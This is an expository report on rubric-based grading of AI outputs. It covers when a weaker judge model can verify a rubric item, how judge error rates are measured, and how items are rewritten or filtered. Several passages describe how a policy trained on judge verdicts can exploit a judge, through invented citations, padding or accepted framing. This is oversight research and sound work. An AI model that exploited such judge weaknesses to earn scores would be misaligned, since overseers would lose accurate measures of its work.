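# Which evaluation criteria a weaker judge can verify

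## What a weaker judge is, and what it means to verify a criterion

Rubric grading is a method for evaluating long, open-ended outputs of AI models, such as research reports, medical advice or customer-service replies. An evaluator lists the requirements that a good output should meet, and a judge decides whether an output meets each one. AI developers adopted the method because most long outputs have no single correct answer for a program to compare them with, and because one overall mark gives little idea of what went wrong. They use the scores to compare models and, increasingly, to train them.

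In this report, the *policy* is the model whose outputs are being evaluated. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own attempts. The *judge*, which many papers call a "verifier", is the model or person that decides whether an output meets a requirement. Each requirement is an *item*, with a yes-or-no answer for any output. The *rubric* is the full list of items, usually with a weight for each.

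### How rubric grading works

*Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) includes a typical instruction to a judge. The judge receives the user's prompt, the policy's response and one rubric item. It must return 1 if the response fully meets the item and 0 otherwise, with a brief reason. It must ignore weaknesses that the item does not cover. For a prohibition ("must not", "never"), it may return 1 only if the forbidden element is entirely absent.

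A formula then turns the verdicts into a score. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of long research reports, scores each task by dividing the total weight of the items passed by the total weight of all items. Suppose a rubric for a report on home heating has four items: the report gives the current subsidy rate correctly (weight 4), compares the running costs of two systems (3), cites a source for every price (2) and stays under 1,000 words (1). A report that fails only on the subsidy rate should score 0.6. If the judge does not know the rate and accepts a wrong figure, the report scores 1.0, the same as a report with the right one.

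A program could count the words in that report. The other items need a judge because, as *ExecRubrics* (2026) points out, nobody can directly compute whether a text satisfies a requirement written in ordinary language, so what the item means in practice depends on the judge. *PReMISE* (2026) gives the example of a rubric that asks for a "helpful, factual, and clear" reply. A judge using such a vague rubric may rate a well-written reply highly even though it promises customers 60 days to return electronics when the shop's policy allows only 30.

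Grading methods differ in how much of this a user can inspect. *Autorubric* (2026), an open-source grading framework, sends each item to the judge separately and keeps every verdict. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Liu, Harrington and colleagues had the judge read the whole rubric and return a single rating, so there are no verdicts on individual items to compare with the truth.

### Why the judge is often weaker than the policy

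The usual reason to use a weaker judge is cost, and anyone who grades in volume has a reason to pick the least capable judge that seems good enough. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026), the judge graded 2,048 answers at every training step, 32 for each of 64 prompts, and grading took up most of the running time. The team had a large model, GPT-OSS-120B, write the rubrics once and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B do the repeated grading. Prices differ widely even among cheap judges. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities and no text, graded 5,003 pairs of an output and a criterion in 29 seconds for about six cents. Gemini 3.8 Flash, from a tier that its vendor sells as fast and inexpensive, cost 325 times as much.

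In some fields, human experts also can't keep up with checking the policies' work. In February, OpenAI published its attempts at ten research-level proofs in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) and noted that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. On October 6, the company released AI results on 372 open problems in mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 42% came with a complete certificate from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Three other proofs had to be withdrawn within days, and 14 needed repairs. The day after the release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that almost no human had yet understood any of the proofs.

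In some areas, such as executive decisions, human experts are still stronger than the models they grade. *EuroExec* (2026) tested six frontier models on 413 questions about such decisions. By the benchmark's standard, human experts solved more than 90% of them and the best models solved about half.

### What "weaker" means

Papers on judges use "weak" in at least three ways, and a result about one kind of weakness need not hold for another. Here a *weaker judge* is one that does worse than the policy at the task being graded. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies this case, for instance by pairing Qwen3.5-35B with the much smaller Qwen3-4B. *Variation in Verification* (2025) compares judges with each other instead, and calls Qwen2.5-7B weak relative to GPT-4o regardless of which model wrote the answers. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026), weak verification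 is a low-effort score, and strong verification is a high-effort check that settles whether a response is correct. The problem there is to decide when the low-effort score is enough to accept or reject a response.

A judge can have one of these weaknesses without the others. For example, a professor with ten minutes and no library may know far more than the policy but still miss an invented citation that a small model with a search engine would find.

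A judge can be small and cheap without being weaker than the policy it grades. Bhattarai's policy had 8 billion parameters and its judge had 20 billion. Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy under judges that included one with 235 billion. We can learn a good deal about rubric rewards from experiments like these, but they are weak evidence about policies that are more capable than their judges.

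The information a judge is given can matter more than its ability. A *reference answer* is a correct answer, or a source containing it, given to the judge in advance. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had six inexpensive model configurations answer 24 open-ended exam questions and grade one another's answers. Which answer was being graded explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, while which judge graded it explained 0.2%. Removing the rubric's criteria and keeping only the official answer made no measurable difference. A judge that could not have written the correct answer can apparently still compare other answers with a reference answer, if one exists.

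### Counting a judge's errors

An evaluator tests a judge on outputs whose correct verdict, the *gold label*, is already established. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is how often the judge accepts outputs that meet the item, and the *true negative rate* (TNR) is how often it rejects outputs that fail the item. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the two rates, and random guessing scores 50% on average.

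Suppose 900 of 1,000 outputs meet an item and 100 fail it. The table compares a judge that accepts everything with a judge that checks but makes mistakes.

| Judge | Good outputs accepted | Good outputs rejected | Faulty outputs accepted | Faulty outputs rejected | Plain accuracy | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 900 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
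| Checks, with mistakes | 810 | 90 | 20 | 80 | 89% | 90% | 80% | 85% |

The judge that accepts every output without looking at it has the higher plain accuracy. Plain accuracy equals p × TPR + (1 − p) × TNR, where p is the share of outputs that meet the item, so when p is 0.9 the TPR has nine times the weight of the TNR. A judge beats blanket acceptance only if the errors it catches outnumber the good outputs it wrongly rejects, and here the judge catches 80 errors but wrongly rejects 90 good outputs. The accuracy of blanket acceptance equals p, so it rises as the policy improves.

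In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) build this threshold into their measure of verification by subtracting the score a judge would get by always giving the more common verdict. When 10% of candidates are wrong, a useful verifier must therefore score above 0.9. The checking judge in the table scores just below that, but only 20 of the 830 outputs it accepts are faulty, about 2.4%, compared with 10% for a judge that accepts everything. Whether this improvement justifies wrongly rejecting 90 outputs depends on how much harm a missed error does.

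Balanced accuracy does not depend on the share of good outputs, but it can hide which rate is low. A judge scores 75% if it accepts every good output and half the faulty ones, but also if it rejects every faulty output and half the good ones. The TNR, the share of faulty outputs the judge rejects, is a better measure of whether it catches errors.

### Is checking easier than producing?

A weaker judge is useful without a reference answer only if checking some things takes less ability than producing them. The AI researcher Jason Wei set out this idea in a 2025 essay, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. *Verification asymmetry* is the difference in difficulty between producing an answer and checking one. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Engineers need years to write the code behind Instagram, but any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. Other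 tasks take about as much effort to check as to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers, for example, means doing the addition again. Some things are harder to check than to produce. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet takes one sentence to propose and years to test.

The essay example is uncomfortably close to rubric grading, where the outputs are long and full of statements. Preparation can make checking easier. Wei notes that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and that tests with ample coverage do the same for some code. A list of famous players helps with a request like "name a Dutch soccer player", but many answers would still take work to check.

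Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He gives five conditions for such a task:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. A check takes seconds.
3. Many checks can run at the same time.
4. The result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Solutions to one problem can be ranked by how good they are.

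His example, the search for the smallest hexagon that will hold 11 unit hexagons, meets all five conditions. A model used as a judge usually meets the conditions on speed and scale for any item, even one it cannot check. The fourth condition is the one a weaker judge may not meet.

Experimental evidence supports the asymmetry for facts. Davidson and colleagues trained models from four families on invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to tell a correct statement from an incorrect one before they could supply the answer themselves. The researchers call this difference a *generation-verification gap*, and they separate the factual kind from a computational kind (solving versus checking) and an aesthetic kind (recognizing prose one could not write). *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses the phrase in a nearly opposite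 sense, for cases where a model has produced a correct answer and the verifiers fail to pick it out.

Some AI alignment researchers object that checking is not easier than solving in general. The intuition that it is comes largely from computer science, where it is widely conjectured that P ≠ NP. But NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture supports only the claim that where checking is easy, it is easier than solving. For other problems, checking can be harder. For example, anyone can write a program that halts, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it halts. Everyday examples may also mislead. Reviewing a paper looks easier than writing one partly because nobody expects a reviewer to catch every mistake.

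The reply is that these hard cases have something particular in common. They involve an adversary, who looks for whatever the checker will miss, or a claim about all possible inputs, such as the claim that a piece of software has no security hole. Without those, a client who cannot tell whether a program halts can send it back and ask for a simpler one. Even a security hole is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out. (The objectors answer that confirming one hole after another never shows that none remain.)

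The reply seems right about where the difficulty lies, but it is less reassuring for rubrics than it sounds. A judge can confirm "The report mentions side effects" from one passage, but it must check every sentence to confirm "The report contains no false statement." A policy that learns from a judge's verdicts also puts pressure on the judge much as an adversary would, even without intent, because training reinforces whatever the judge accepts. A judge that sends back everything it cannot follow protects its TNR but lowers its TPR, and the good outputs it rejects may be the policy's best.

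### Agreement and confidence without verification

A judge *verifies* an item when its verdict rests on work that would have had a different result if the output had failed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* makes a similar distinction between verification, in which the judge does its own work, such as tracing the policy's code, and "frame inheritance". In frame inheritance, the judge accepts the policy's account of the problem and checks the answer against that account. In 35–70% of wrongful acceptances on programming problems, the judge ran only the test cases that the policy or a critic model had published. Reviewers also marked 30–75% of the correct rejections in the weak Qwen pairing as "lucky", meaning that the judge had not done the work to justify them, though such rejections still raise a measured TNR.

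Adding judges helps only to the extent that their errors are independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine judges on a panel were wrong on the same 51 items (5.1%), where independent errors would predict fewer than one. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) estimate that their ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Three frontier models from different companies were each 91–93% accurate, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), the mathematician Najib Idrissi describes giving a promising proof to two or three models. Their objections save him time, but he does not count their agreement as confirmation.

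A judge's confidence is also weak evidence that it verified a criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch found that 96% of the other judges' verdicts repeated the errors about which Jev was most confident, compared with the 50% expected if errors were independent. Part of this may come from the human labels, since raters can follow conventions that aren't written in the rubric. A judge's stated reason is not much better evidence. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* has the judge give its verdict first and then a justification consistent with it, so the judge will give a plausible reason whether or not it checked anything.

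*Silent failure* occurs when a judge stops catching errors on an item while its scores and confidence look normal. An experiment by Davidson and colleagues shows how hard this can be to notice. They retrained their models to replace an old answer with a new one. The models gave the new answer when asked for the fact, but when asked to verify answers, they still accepted the old one as well as the new one.

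## Sorting a rubric by what each item requires of the judge

Before testing any judge, an evaluator can sort a rubric's items by what a judge must do to reach a correct verdict on each one. The evaluator can then identify the items that need a source or a tool, and those that a weaker judge will probably get wrong even if its verdicts look normal. Testing is still needed to show whether a judge is reliable.

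Asking a capable model whether a rubric is sound is a poor substitute for sorting its items. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) took 60 expert-written rubrics and damaged each one in eight ways. In one of these, which they called "ungrounded verification", an item still demanded a factual check but no longer gave the values, sources or procedure needed to do it. They then showed Claude Opus 4.8 the damaged rubrics and the 60 originals and asked it to name the defect, if any. It correctly identified none of the 60 cases of ungrounded verification, and it found fault with 82% of the originals. It often answered that a rubric graded the wrong thing, so it may have noticed some of the missing sources but mislabeled the problem.

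### Six questions to ask of each item

1. Is the evidence in the output, in an outside source, in the result of running something, or only in the judge's own reasoning?
2. Is the evidence in one place or scattered?
3. Does the item say that something is present, or that nothing bad is present?
4. Must the judge solve the task to decide?
5. Is there a fixed right answer, or do experts disagree?
6. Does the policy gain by making a failure look like a success?

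A rubric item suits a weaker judge when the evidence for it is in the output, because the judge only has to read. It also suits one when the evidence is an outside document or test result that somebody supplies. Without that document or result, the judge relies on its memory or on how plausible the claim sounds. If the evidence exists only in the judge's own reasoning, the verdict can be no better than that reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), similarly groups rubrics by whether they rest on the task's requirements, observed behavior or outside knowledge. That grouping describes where a criterion comes from but doesn't show whether a given judge can apply it.

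Scattered evidence gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that reads any single citation correctly 98% of the time will read all of 40 citations correctly only about 45% of the time, if its errors are independent. The outputs can also be very long. In the benchmark from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi et al., 2026), research reports average 7,100 tokens (word fragments) and coding agents' records average 49,400. The researchers found that a common mistake among frontier judges was accepting partial evidence as if it met the whole requirement.

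To verify that an output contains nothing bad, the judge has to check all of it. Peng and colleagues give a condensed version of a real case in which an assistant had hidden instructions never to reveal secret keys and never to mention that rule. A user asked for a key, and the assistant refused, citing the rule. The rubric item asked whether the assistant had avoided quoting or paraphrasing its instructions. The judge passed the response because the assistant had kept the key secret, even though it had revealed the rule. A ban on one named thing is much easier to check, since the judge knows what to look for. When an item requires something to be absent, a rejection is also easier to trust than an acceptance, provided the judge can quote the offending passage.

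If the judge must solve the task, verifying an answer is no easier than producing one. A judge that is worse than the policy will then reject correct answers that differ from its own and accept wrong ones that match. A practical test is whether someone without specialized knowledge could decide the item. This test comes from the style guide in *Rubricon*, an automatic rubric writer by Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026).

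When an item has no fixed right answer, a judge's TPR and TNR measure only its agreement with the experts who supplied the labels, and experts disagree more than one might expect. *FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a study of financial reports, found 81% pairwise agreement on yes-or-no verdicts among three analysts with about ten years' experience each. A definition can remove disagreement caused by vague wording, but not disagreement about what good work is.

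The last question, whether faking success takes much less effort than achieving it, matters most when the policy trains on the verdicts. A fake summary takes about as much effort as a real one, so the policy gains little from it. An invented citation takes far less effort than a genuine one. Some rubrics reward padding. Aich and colleagues give the example of a rubric for a recommendation that awards five points for ten advantages and five for ten disadvantages, without checking whether any of them are relevant.

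### From the answers to a provisional class

The answers do not add up to a score, because a single bad answer can put an item out of reach. An evaluator can instead go down this list and stop at the first description that fits:

- *Program*: software can settle the item, so it needs no judge.
- *Expertise*: the judge must solve the task, or a substantial part of it, and may be worse at this than the policy.
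- *Material*: the judge needs something that the output does not contain, such as a source, a correct figure or a definition.
- *Reading*: the judge can decide from the output alone.

An item's class stays the same if its evidence is scattered, if it claims that nothing bad is present, or if success is easy to fake, but each of these is a reason to trust the class less.

Suppose a company asks a policy whether to move its orders to a new database. The policy benchmarks several databases on the company's servers, which log every run. It then writes a long report recommending one, along with a script that moves the data. The rubric has ten items.

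| No. | Item | Where is the evidence? | One place? | What must the judge establish? | Must it solve the task? | Fixed answer? | Cheap to fake? | Provisional class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The report is under 3,000 words | Output | Whole text | A count | No | Yes | No | Program |
| 2 | The report has a summary | Output | Yes | Presence | No | Yes | No | Reading |
| 3 | The tone is neutral | Output | Scattered | Nothing bad | No | Not without a definition | Partly | Material (a definition) |
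| 4 | Each cited source supports its sentence | Outside sources | Scattered | Presence, for every citation | No | Mostly | Yes | Material (the cited documents) |
| 5 | The latency figures are right | Benchmark logs | Several places | Nothing bad | No | Yes | Yes | Material (the logs) |
| 6 | The script passes the supplied tests | Execution result | Yes | Presence | No | Yes | Yes | Program |
| 7 | The script never loses data under concurrent writes | Judge's reasoning | Scattered | Nothing bad | Yes | Yes | Yes | Expertise |
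| 8 | The conclusion follows from the benchmarks | Judge's reasoning about the output | Several places | Presence | In part | Mostly | Yes | Expertise |
| 9 | No important risk is omitted | Judge's reasoning | Nowhere in the output | Nothing bad | Yes | No | Yes | Expertise |
| 10 | The best option is recommended | Judge's reasoning | Scattered | Presence | Yes | Not always | Yes | Expertise |

Even for the word limit, someone has to decide whether code and tables count. Aich and colleagues make the same point about "exactly 20 pages", which is ambiguous until someone specifies the formatting.

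Item 5 concerns latency, the time a database takes to respond. A judge with the logs only has to compare numbers. Without them, the judge can notice an absurd figure but not a plausible wrong one.

Items 6 and 7 concern the same script, but item 7 is much harder to judge. For item 6, the tests either pass or fail, as long as the evaluator runs them and does not rely on the policy's account. Peng and colleagues similarly told their human graders not to treat a plan to do something as evidence that the agent did it. Item 7 covers every order in which several programs might change the data at the same time. One order that loses data proves a failure, but even many successful runs don't prove that no such order exists, so a script can easily pass item 6 and fail item 7.

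Item 8 requires the least of the judge among the Expertise items because the report contains both the benchmarks and the conclusion. A judge might well notice if the report recommended the slowest database without giving a reason. It is less likely to notice if the report recommended the database fastest at reading data to a company that mostly writes data.

Item 9 requires the judge to identify the risks itself, because the text doesn't show which ones were omitted. A long list of minor risks can also make a report look thorough. Item 10 requires the judge to repeat the whole analysis, and experts may still weigh cost against speed differently.

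The company presumably cares most about items 7 to 10, and these are the four that a weaker judge is least able to check.

### Rewriting an item so that it carries its answer

An item's class depends heavily on its wording. A judge needs medical knowledge to decide whether "the medical advice is correct", but only has to read the reply to decide whether it "states that the drug is contraindicated in pregnancy" (that pregnant patients should not take it), because the item supplies the medical fact.

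In their style guide, Tkachenko and colleagues reject the item "Mentions the male lead actor in the 2021 movie 'Dune: Part One'" because a grader would have to look him up, so they add the name Timothée Chalamet. When several answers are correct, the item can list them. Their rewritten item about the cast of *The Princess Bride* names 18 actors.

In the database example, item 5 could become "states that the recommended database had a median write latency of 14 milliseconds", if the logs show this. Part of item 9 could become "warns that the company cannot return to the old database once it stops receiving new orders". Both new items belong to the Reading class.

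Rewriting an item still takes expertise, but the rubric's writer supplies it once instead of the judge supplying it for every output. This fails if the writer does not know the answer either, which is likely when the policy is better than the available experts. The new item also covers less than the old one. For example, a reply can state the contraindication and still recommend a dangerous dose. If the writer turns item 9 into five named risks, finding or missing a sixth does not affect a report's score.

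A partly rewritten rubric item can be worse than the original. For example, "States the vendor's outage rate" requires a figure but doesn't give the correct one. If the task doesn't supply it either, a judge that checks only whether a figure is present will reward an invented number and penalize a writer who admits the figure is missing. Tkachenko and colleagues therefore tell the rubric-writing model to drop such an item, or to word it so that the honest answer passes too. They also have the model look for a wrong answer that would pass each new item and a correct answer that would fail it. If it finds either, it must reconsider the item.

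Compound items usually need splitting. "Includes the Greek alphabet and states that it has 24 letters" gives no credit to an answer that does only one of the two. A longitude and a latitude can stay together, since neither is much use alone. Item 4 contains a separate item for each citation. Automatic measures of rubric quality may reward merging items instead. When Aich and colleagues merged pairs of items, the rubrics' average relevance score rose because each merged item covered more of the task.

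An empty answer passes any item that only bans something, so *Rubricon* has a model flag such items. It suggests replacing "Does not fabricate data" with an item requiring the answer to calculate with the values in the prompt. It makes exceptions for necessary safety rules and for common mistakes that only a ban can describe sensibly. The same step flags "Labels any assumed values as assumptions", on the grounds that it rewards hedging over analysis. Flagging it seems a mistake for a report like the one on databases, because the item is fairly easy to check and a reader needs to know which numbers the policy assumed.

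### Filtering out items that a judge cannot check

Bad rubric items can make a judge less accurate than it would be with no rubric. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o picked the better of two answers 55.6% of the time without a rubric, but only 42.9% of the time with rubrics that a model had written from the prompt alone. Letting the model see sample answers before writing the rubric raised accuracy to 66.8%, and splitting, filtering and reweighting the items raised it to 73.3%. Most of the improvement over the prompt-only rubrics therefore came from showing the model sample answers.

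Some filters use only the text of an item. Peng and colleagues removed items that depended on personal preference, combined several conditions or lacked the information needed for a verdict. For example, they dropped a demand for the "most up-to-date" information unless the task fixed a date or source. They removed only about 6% of the items, since human experts had written the rubrics. Even so, two groups of human graders disagreed on nearly 10% of what remained. The researchers acknowledge that their benchmark does not measure all the ambiguity that judges meet in real use, so a judge's good score on it is little evidence of how well that judge would handle a rubric full of items like 3, 9 and 10.

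*From Structure to Validity* (2026) has a model score each item on several properties, including whether it is concrete, unambiguous and "verifiable", meaning answerable with yes or no from the response. Applied strictly, this definition would exclude items 4, 5 and 6 because their evidence lies outside the report, although they are easy to check once the judge has the documents, logs or test results. It could also accept item 10, because a judge can always answer yes or no to "The best option is recommended", even without knowing which option is best.

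Other filters use the verdicts that an item produces. Luan and colleagues started with 14,450 model-written items and kept the 3,687 (25.5%) on which three frontier judges agreed for all ten reports on the same question. A rejected item could still be checkable. In a sample, the three judges agreed on 85% of individual verdicts. At that rate, if disagreements fell at random, only about 19% of equally clear items would survive ten reports.

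In the sample, the filter also errs in both directions. Where the judges disagreed, the three human analysts were unanimous 40% of the time, so the filter discards some items that people find clear. Where the judges were unanimous, the analysts disagreed 17% of the time. Luan and colleagues note that the verdicts on their "gold" items are reproducible but not necessarily correct, since judges can share errors.

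*Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of real chats in Brazilian Portuguese, drops items that all 16 tested models pass, items that all of them fail, and items whose verdict changes when the judge repeats the same evaluation. It also drops items that the two best models fail and the worst one passes. Each rule removes some noise, but each can also remove something valuable:

- If a judge cannot detect data loss and accepts every script, item 7 will look trivial, and the filter will delete the only item about data loss.
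- An item that every current model fails may become the most informative one when a better model arrives.
- An item that only the best models fail may be catching a fault that comes with greater ability, such as more convincing invented citations. Shen and colleagues and *Rubricon* also remove items that favor a weaker model's answers, so they run the same risk.

In some fields, a list of separate rubric items may be unable to capture what experts value. Chen and colleagues cite JudgmentBench, a benchmark of legal work, where rubric scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with the true quality ranking, compared with 0.91 for direct comparisons between two pieces of work.

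An evaluator can also keep a doubtful item but reduce its weight. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* gives the judge each item in six differently worded prompts and lowers the item's weight as the verdicts disagree more. Items about format usually get stable verdicts, while items about tone or helpfulness are less certain. The method improves on equal weights in most reported comparisons, but it cannot detect a judge that is consistently wrong. If a judge accepts a faulty script under all six wordings, the formula gives that verdict the highest possible weight before normalizing the weights to add up to one.

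## Measuring a judge's accuracy item by item

A provisional class is only a prediction of how well a judge will do. To test it, an evaluator needs enough outputs with gold labels to measure the judge's accuracy separately on each kind of item. Overall accuracy can hide the fact that a judge reliably spots a missing heading but rarely notices a broken argument.

### Making the gold labels

The outputs must stay fixed because each gold label applies to one particular output and doesn't carry over if the policy writes a new version. With fixed outputs, an evaluator can also rerun the test with another judge or prompt without collecting new labels.

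Two people should label every output independently, and someone should settle their disagreements by checking the evidence. This matters most when failures are rare. Suppose 950 outputs meet an item and 50 fail it, and one careful labeler gets 2% of each group wrong. The labeler marks 68 outputs as failures, but 19 of them are good. A perfect judge would accept those 19, so its measured TNR would be only 49 out of 68, or 72%. Two such labelers with independent errors would both mark the same good output as a failure only 0.04% of the time, so nearly every mistake would show up as a disagreement.

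Peng and colleagues followed this procedure for RuVerBench, their benchmark of rubric items for long outputs. They gave nine professional annotation teams a pilot test and hired the most accurate one for research reports and the most accurate for coding. An internal group then labeled everything again without seeing the hired teams' labels or any model's verdicts. The two sets of labels agreed 90.4% of the time, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The instructions put the burden of proof on the output, so annotators could not pass it merely because they saw no violation. The work took about 500 hours, which the researchers value at $24,500.

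### How many failing outputs a test needs

Only failing outputs provide information about a judge's TNR. The standard formula for the number required is

n = z² × TNR × (1 − TNR) / d²

where d is the margin of error and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For a TNR near 0.9 and a margin of 5 points, n is 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05², or about 138 failing outputs. If only 5% of outputs fail the item, the evaluator must label about 2,800 to find that many. The same labels would measure a TPR near 0.9 to within about one point.

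| Share of outputs that fail the item | Outputs to label for a margin of 10 points | Outputs to label for a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 170 | 690 |
| 5% | 690 | 2,800 |
| 1% | 3,500 | 13,800 |

Labeling for RuVerBench took about 12 minutes per item. At that rate, 2,800 labels would cost about $28,000 and test the judge on a single rubric item.

Few evaluators will collect that much data, so they pool items of the same kind, such as whether a citation supports its sentence. Pooling assumes that the judge does about equally well on all of them. It also makes the formula understate the uncertainty, because a judge that misreads a report will probably get several items about that report wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch allow for this by calculating their margins of error by randomly resampling whole outputs, each with all its criteria, instead of single verdicts.

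Judges with similar balanced accuracy can make opposite errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on judges' errors, includes a model that graded answers to a set of math problems with a TPR of 83.8% and a TNR of 66.4%, so it accepted about a third of the wrong answers. In a different test, AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores math answers, had a TPR of 60.8% and a TNR of 98.0%, so it accepted almost no wrong answers but rejected about 39% of the correct ones. Their balanced accuracies are 75% and 79%.

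A prompt that makes a judge catch more errors can also make it flag more sound work. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), models looked for missing premises in chains of reasoning. They caught 31% of the omissions with a generic prompt and 79% with a prompt that listed types of error, and under both prompts they wrongly flagged 20% of the sound chains. A prompt aimed at omissions raised the catch rate to 90%, but the models then flagged half of the sound chains. Its balanced accuracy was 70%, compared with about 80% for the prompt that listed error types, so an evaluator who measured only the catch rate would choose the less accurate prompt.

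### What planting errors distorts

Evaluators can create rare failures instead of searching for them. They take outputs that meet an item, put an error into each one and count how many the judge rejects. Testing 138 planted errors gives the same margin of error as testing 2,800 natural outputs, but it only measures how well the judge catches the kinds of errors someone thought to plant.

Planted errors are usually easier to catch than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) describes a system that checks a model's answers to questions about a database and withholds the doubtful ones. For the kinds of error that needed a judge, the system withheld 70–90% of the answers with a planted error. It withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model had produced by itself. The 70–90% figure also overstates the system's ability to detect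 planted errors, because it withheld at least a third of the same answers before the errors were added. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a judge scored 0.939 on false statements planted in clinical notes, but 0.827 on errors curated by physicians. The researchers also point out that each of their test notes contains only one planted error, whereas a real note can contain several.

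*EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, has a better control. Each judge saw a step with a planted error and, separately, the original step. The researchers counted the error as caught only if the judge flagged the altered step but not the original. They planted 60 one-digit slips and 60 conceptual errors, such as a misstated rule that changed no numbers. The four judges labeled at most about a third of the conceptual errors as errors. An evaluator who planted only digit slips would have missed this.

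Planted errors are therefore better for ruling out a bad judge than for approving a good one. A judge that misses half of them will probably do no better on real errors. If a judge catches 95%, the evaluator still needs to test it on some real errors. Even 30 would be enough to tell whether its TNR on real errors is near 90% or near 50%, since the margin of error is about 11 points at 90% and 18 points at 50%.

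### How judges differ by kind of item

RuVerBench contains 2,458 items with human labels, 1,615 on research reports and 843 on the much longer records of coding agents. Peng and colleagues tested 18 judges, each of which saw one output and one item at a time. The policies that produced the outputs included Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, so the smaller judges were very probably weaker than some of the policies they graded. The table gives balanced accuracy for four of the judges.

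| Kind of item | What it concerns | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Research reports* | | | | | |
| Format | Structure and presentation | 95.6 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 49.7 |
| Numbers | Counts, dates and limits | 93.8 | 93.3 | 85.9 | 51.3 |
| Facts | Claims, evidence and coverage | 93.8 | 91.0 | 82.3 | 52.2 |
| Logic | Reasoning and conditions | 95.7 | 86.4 | 82.1 | 53.4 |
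| *Coding records* | | | | | |
| Task | The requested outcome | 84.7 | 86.4 | 80.0 | 56.8 |
| Planning | Keeping track of progress | 83.7 | 92.6 | 80.1 | 62.8 |
| Tools | Correct use of tools and their results | 90.3 | 89.7 | 59.2 | 72.0 |
| Rules | System and project rules | 87.3 | 88.9 | 69.8 | 55.2 |

On research reports, replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge lowers the score by less than 4 points on Format, 11.5 on Facts and nearly 14 on Logic. The overall score falls by 9 points, which is a poor estimate of the drop on any of the three. On coding records, replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-OSS-20B lowers the score by 6 points on Task and 30 on Tools. The large drop on Tools is unsurprising, because a judge may have to inspect every tool call in a very long record to check a single item.

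The best judges do about as well as people. Against the final labels, the hired annotators and the internal group averaged 94.5 on research reports and 90.5 on coding records. This comparison slightly favors the people, because any error that both groups made became the final label.

The coding figures are less certain than they look, because only 145 of the 843 coding items had a failing output. Tools items make up about 11% of the coding set, so if failures are spread evenly, only about 16 Tools items had a failing output, and a single wrong verdict on one of those lowers balanced accuracy on Tools by 3 points. Llama-3.1-8B, which was close to chance on most other kinds of item, scored 72.0 on Tools, almost the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6 (72.1). Some of that result must be luck. GPT-OSS-20B's 30-point deficit is probably too large to be luck, but a 5-point difference on Tools is too small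 to justify choosing one judge over another.

The researchers also report only balanced accuracy for each kind of item, so GPT-OSS-20B's 59.2 on Tools could come from missing failures, rejecting good outputs, or both.

For research reports, a judge could get a high Facts score and still accept every invented claim. The judges received the question, the report and one criterion, but no sources, and had to say whether the report adequately covered that criterion. The criterion usually supplies the fact and the judge looks for it in the report, so this is a Reading item. The researchers had also filtered out ambiguous and unverifiable items, so every remaining label is one that people could settle.

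### Why format looks easy in one benchmark and hard in another

In a second benchmark, of items about following instructions, format appears to be difficult. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, started with 20,685 items that people had written or verified, and collected responses from nine open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They then selected items in three steps:

1. Four judges read each response with its whole list of items. The team discarded every item on which all four agreed.
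2. The same judges reconsidered each remaining item separately. If they now agreed, the item entered the easy set, with their shared verdict as its label.
3. If they still disagreed, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the judges' arguments and gave their own verdicts. If those two agreed, the item entered the hard set. Otherwise the team dropped it.

This left 2,034 easy items and 1,452 hard ones, about 17% of the original pool. GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 84.4% on the easy set and 56.0% on the hard set, not far above chance. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 89.6% to 75.9%.

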